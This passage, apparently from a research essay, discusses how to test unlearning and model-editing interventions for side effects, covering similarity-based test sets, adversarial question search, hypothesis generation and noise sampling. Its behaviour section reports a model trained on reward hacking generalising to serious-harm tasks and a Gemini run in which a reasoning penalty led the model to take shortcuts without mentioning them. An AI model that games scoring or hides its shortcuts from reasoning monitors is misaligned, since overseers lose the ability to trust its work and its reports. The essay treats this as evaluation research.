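Even if damage rose steeply with human-judged similarity, that wouldn't prove that testers need human judgments. Many items that people judge similar are also close together inside the model, so human judgments might predict damage only because they resemble that closeness. To separate the two, researchers need items that people judge similar but that are far apart inside the model, or the reverse.

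Researchers would split the candidates for each target at the median of human similarity and again at the median of closeness inside the original model, which gives four groups. Earlier studies used similar designs. Ansteeg and colleagues separated meaning from form, and Rodriguez and colleagues separated category membership from similarity by splitting each category's items at the median similarity. The examples in the table are guesses, and the damage figures are invented to show two possible results.

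| Group | Example | Damage if both kinds of similarity matter | Damage if only the model's matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| near for people and for the model | viola | 38% | 30% |
| near for people only | ukulele | 22% | 6% |
| near for the model only | sonata | 24% | 29% |
| far for both | hammer | 6% | 6% |

In the third column, items that people judge near have more damage than items they judge far. The difference is 14 points among items that are near for the model (38 minus 24) and 16 points among items that are far for it (22 minus 6), an average of 15. In the last column, the average difference is 0.5 points, so human similarity would add almost nothing to a prediction based on the model's own closeness.

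People and the model disagree on fairly few items. If human and model similarity have a correlation of 0.7, only about 13% of the candidates will be near the target for people only, and another 13% for the model only. Getting ten of each takes about 80 candidates. A map of 80 items in five dimensions needs roughly 12,600 judgments. Four such maps, perhaps of instruments, animals, foods and tools, would cost about $2,500 in total at five cents a judgment, and each could supply five targets.

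Researchers would then erase each of the 20 targets from a fresh copy of the model, ideally with several methods and in more than one model. The number of targets matters more than the number of questions. Suppose the effect of human similarity varies between targets with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% interval around the average effect would be about seven points either way with 20 targets and about four with 50. These figures assume that the targets are independent, which is doubtful when five of them share a map.

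The similarity judgments must come from human volunteers rather than a language model, because the experiment measures what human judgments add to a model's. Under Huynh's rule for embeddings, SPoSE counts as human data because its numbers come from people's choices, while an embedding learned from text doesn't.

Closeness within the model is harder to measure. Researchers could use the model's representations at some layer or its gradients, and these may give different results. If they chose a poor measure, human similarity might seem to help only because it made up for the measure's errors. They should therefore try several measures and check whether adding human similarity improves predictions for targets not used to fit the regression. They should also include an ordinary text embedding, since a tester without human data would use one.

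The result would count against human judgments if items near only for people were damaged no more than items far for both, and the interval ruled out a difference of, say, five points. It would also count against them if human similarity didn't improve predictions for new targets. A more practical comparison would give three testers the same number of questions, with one choosing neighbours from human judgments, one from a text embedding and one from a language model's suggestions. If the human list missed damage that the cheaper lists found, and found none that they missed, there would be little reason to pay for it when looking for side effects.

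## What would such a test set still miss?

A test set built from human judgments works best for targets like violins, which most people know something about. It is harder to build for dangerous knowledge, and harder still for behaviour. It also can't reveal damage to anything nobody thought to include.

### Dangerous knowledge

Volunteers can supply new judgments about well-known people and events, which the published norms mostly leave out. But few volunteers could say whether gene sequencing or vaccine production is more like growing a dangerous virus.

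Specialists could provide similarity judgments in their own fields, and they have already sorted trees this way. But a tester interested in virology or computer security would probably have to collect new judgments, which would cost much more than five cents each. The results might also have to stay private, because a list of what experts consider closest to a dangerous procedure could help someone work out the procedure itself.

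Pictures of weapons are easier to cover, since THINGS already includes many weapons and tools. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that unlearning pictures of weapons may make a model worse at recognising similar-looking tools or sports equipment, though it doesn't test this.

In work on text, some researchers test "adjacent" knowledge without choosing similar facts. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made Zephyr 7B unlearn dangerous biology and cybersecurity, then asked it ordinary MMLU questions with material from the removed subject added to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after three methods: RMU; RMU-LAT, a version trained to make the forgetting last; and RA², their own method, which moves the model's representations of dangerous text towards those of nearby harmless text.

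| Questions | Original | RMU | RMU-LAT | RA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous biology (should fall) | 63.7 | 28.6 | 30.6 | 29.8 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| MMLU, with related content inside the question | 61.1 | 52.6 | 46.7 | 56.9 |
| MMLU, after a question about the removed subject | 55.9 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 42.2 |

Of the three methods, RMU-LAT did best on plain MMLU questions and worst when a dangerous question came first, where it scored 24.5%, no better than guessing. In one example, the RMU model correctly identified chlorophyll as what makes plants green, but after an introduction that mentioned biosecurity, it output "This is a saaaa".

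People wouldn't list chlorophyll as a neighbour of biological weapons, so a similarity-based set would miss this failure. An easy remedy is to ask each question twice, once on its own and once after a harmless sentence that mentions the target, such as "My sister plays the violin." As with CounterFact+, the tester also needs to give the original model both versions.

Ling and colleagues' tests have the opposite gap. Most MMLU questions are about unrelated subjects, so the results provide little information about knowledge close to the removed subject, such as how vaccines work. Specialists' judgments would be useful for choosing questions about this closely related knowledge.

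### Behaviour

There seems to be no standard set of human judgments about how similar different behaviours of AI models are. The existing similarity judgments of human actions in videos don't help a tester decide whether flattery is closer to dishonesty or to politeness. People might also disagree more about the similarity of behaviours than about the similarity of objects.

Collecting such norms needn't cost much. Ong and colleagues measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others. By the rule used for the violin map, placing those 67 in five dimensions would take about 10,000 judgments, or $500 at five cents each. Researchers could then check whether the behaviours people find similar are the ones that change together.

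Some neighbours are easy to guess. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training a model on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored. Although the training tasks involved only minor harm, successful reward hacking on tasks involving serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Most testers would probably think to check for the same behaviour at higher stakes. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

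A case from Google would have been harder to anticipate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

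During training, terms related to such shortcuts fell by 61% in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer computed from the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

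The 61% could be very misleading, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at first, and that the number rose by 26%, in line with the signs in its solutions. The shortcuts it didn't mention would then have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

What neighbourhood would have contained this effect? If asked for behaviours similar to taking shortcuts, people might suggest guessing, copying or skipping checks. They would be less likely to suggest taking a shortcut *silently*, because that is a version of the target itself. A tester could find it by splitting the behaviour into what the model does and what it writes:

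| | Mentions a shortcut | Doesn't mention one |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it | an open shortcut | a silent shortcut |
| Doesn't take it | considers a shortcut and rejects it | ordinary work |

A test that only searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have shown an improvement. To fill in the whole table, the tester needs tasks where they can tell from the solution whether the model took a shortcut.

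Under the contrast model, behaviours that differ in only one feature are very similar, so a tester can list the features of the target behaviour and change one at a time. For example, if an engineer steers a model towards shorter answers, the tester could check whether the model also leaves out warnings or stops admitting uncertainty. Human ratings could help to choose among these variants, but someone has to write the variants first.

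### Searching for questions the model fails

Some damage falls far from the target, as it did when gradient ascent harmed unrelated topics in Su's experiments. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for such damage by training one language model to find questions that another could no longer answer after unlearning:

1. They began with harmless questions, some based on keywords from the forget set and some based on the retain set.
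2. The searching model turned these into new questions, which the changed model answered.
3. A third model graded the results. A valid question with a gibberish answer earned the full 10 points, and an invalid question earned none. Varied questions earned a bonus.
4. The searching model learned from these rewards. The researchers kept the questions that scored 10, then removed invalid ones, near-duplicates and any that overlapped with the forget set.

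RMU, one of the four unlearning methods they tested, lowered the model's MMLU score by only about one point. But on questions based on keywords from the forget set, 45.7% of the model's answers got the lowest possible grade, compared with none before unlearning. Among the questions found by the search, the figure was 98.7%.

The 98.7% comes from only 75 questions, which were included because the model had failed them. They show that the failures exist, but they can't be used to estimate how common the failures are or how much knowledge the model lost.

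The search may also stay close to the target. For RMU, the questions it found were similar in meaning to the keyword questions, and Ko and colleagues suspect that the search mostly explored subjects near the removed biology.

A tester also can't rely on protecting whatever the search finds. With another method, LLMU, Ko and colleagues added 600 of the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. A new search still found many failures, as did the searches after two more rounds. A list of failures found in one version of a model may therefore be a poor test of the next version.

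### Asking what has changed

A tester may not know whether to look for wrong answers, a different tone or something else. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest what might have changed. They sorted a large collection of prompts into groups and gave the same prompts to the original and the changed model. For each group, a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and wrote a hypothesis about how the two models differed.

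Another language model then used each hypothesis to guess which of the two models had written answers to prompts that hadn't been used to form that hypothesis. If it did better than chance, the hypothesis might describe a real difference. But with 135 hypotheses and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass by luck even if the two models were identical.

Pope and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It puts the $m$ hypotheses in order of their p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no difference. It then finds the largest $k$ for which

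$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\times0.05,$$

and accepts the first $k$ hypotheses. This is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses to 5%.

In one experiment, researchers made ten ROME edits to a Llama 3 model, including one involving Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model often drifted into Albanian, Belarusian or Soviet politics and described entertainers as political figures. Tests that compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had found almost no change. People asked for things similar to Tirana would probably name other capitals, so a similarity-based set would be unlikely to include questions about entertainers.

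What the method finds still depends on the prompts. When Pope and colleagues studied a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses from prompts about personality and values passed. With prompts that ask a model to complete texts about people and other subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 hypotheses passed. The changed model left answers blank or got facts wrong more often than the original, although the differences were small.

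Accepted hypotheses also need careful reading, because one statement can combine several differences and can help identify a model even if parts of it are false. A tester should treat each one as a suggestion for further questions.

### Sampling around the target

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, avoided choosing neighbours by adding random noise to the embeddings of the words in a prompt. If $E$ contains the original embeddings, the altered version is

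$$\tilde E=E+\Delta,$$

where each number in $\Delta$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ gives samples farther from the original. The noise can affect the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. They made 6,000 samples from CounterFact prompts and compared the model's internal representations before and after editing.

This needs no human labelling, but a sample may not correspond to any fact a person can read, so a tester can see that the representation has changed without being able to tell what information the model has lost.

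The samples are also unlikely to land on real neighbours. GPT-2 XL, one of the models tested, represents each token with 1,600 numbers. In a space with that many dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{1600}=0.025$ with any chosen direction, such as the one from "violin" to "cello". Adding noise to "violin" therefore barely moves it towards "cello", which makes this method better suited to checking stability close to the target than to finding damage further away.

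On GPT-2 XL, such a test set also wouldn't have changed the choice of editing method. Five existing methods ranked in the same order on the noisy samples as on CounterFact's ordinary neighbours, with AlphaEdit best and ROME worst.

### How could testers combine these methods?

| Method | Damage it can find | Main cost | If repeated | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| similarity-based set | changes to the listed items | about $600 for the violin judgments | same questions | straightforward |
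| Ko and colleagues' search | questions answered very badly | training a searching model for each changed model | may find different questions | difficult, since each model gets its own questions |
| Pope and colleagues' hypotheses | differences in content, tone or attitude | about $0.09 per hypothesis | similar strength of evidence, but the number accepted can vary | partly possible with the same prompts |
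| Liu, Chen and colleagues' noise | shifts close to the target | computing time | similar averages with enough samples | easiest between edits to one model |

The similarity-based set is best for comparing interventions, and generating hypotheses is cheap enough to do routinely. Pope and colleagues tested 200 hypotheses for each intervention, which would cost about $18 at nine cents each. If one hypothesis is that the model now describes entertainers as politicians, the tester can write new questions about entertainers to check it.

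The search takes more effort, so it makes most sense for important targets. A tester could start it with questions from every band of the similarity-based set, including the distant controls. Its results should stay out of the main score, because the search selects questions that the model fails. When comparing several changed models, the tester could search each one and score it only on the questions found by searching the others.

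Volunteers could then judge how similar the failed questions are to the target. If many of the worst failures are on questions they judge to be unlike the target, more similarity judgments won't fix the test set.

The tester should also ask some questions drawn at random from a large, varied collection. If the tester asks 300 and every answer stays the same, they can be 95% confident that the intervention changed fewer than about 1% of the answers in that collection, since $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$. That would rule out widespread damage across the collection, but not damage concentrated in a small part of it.
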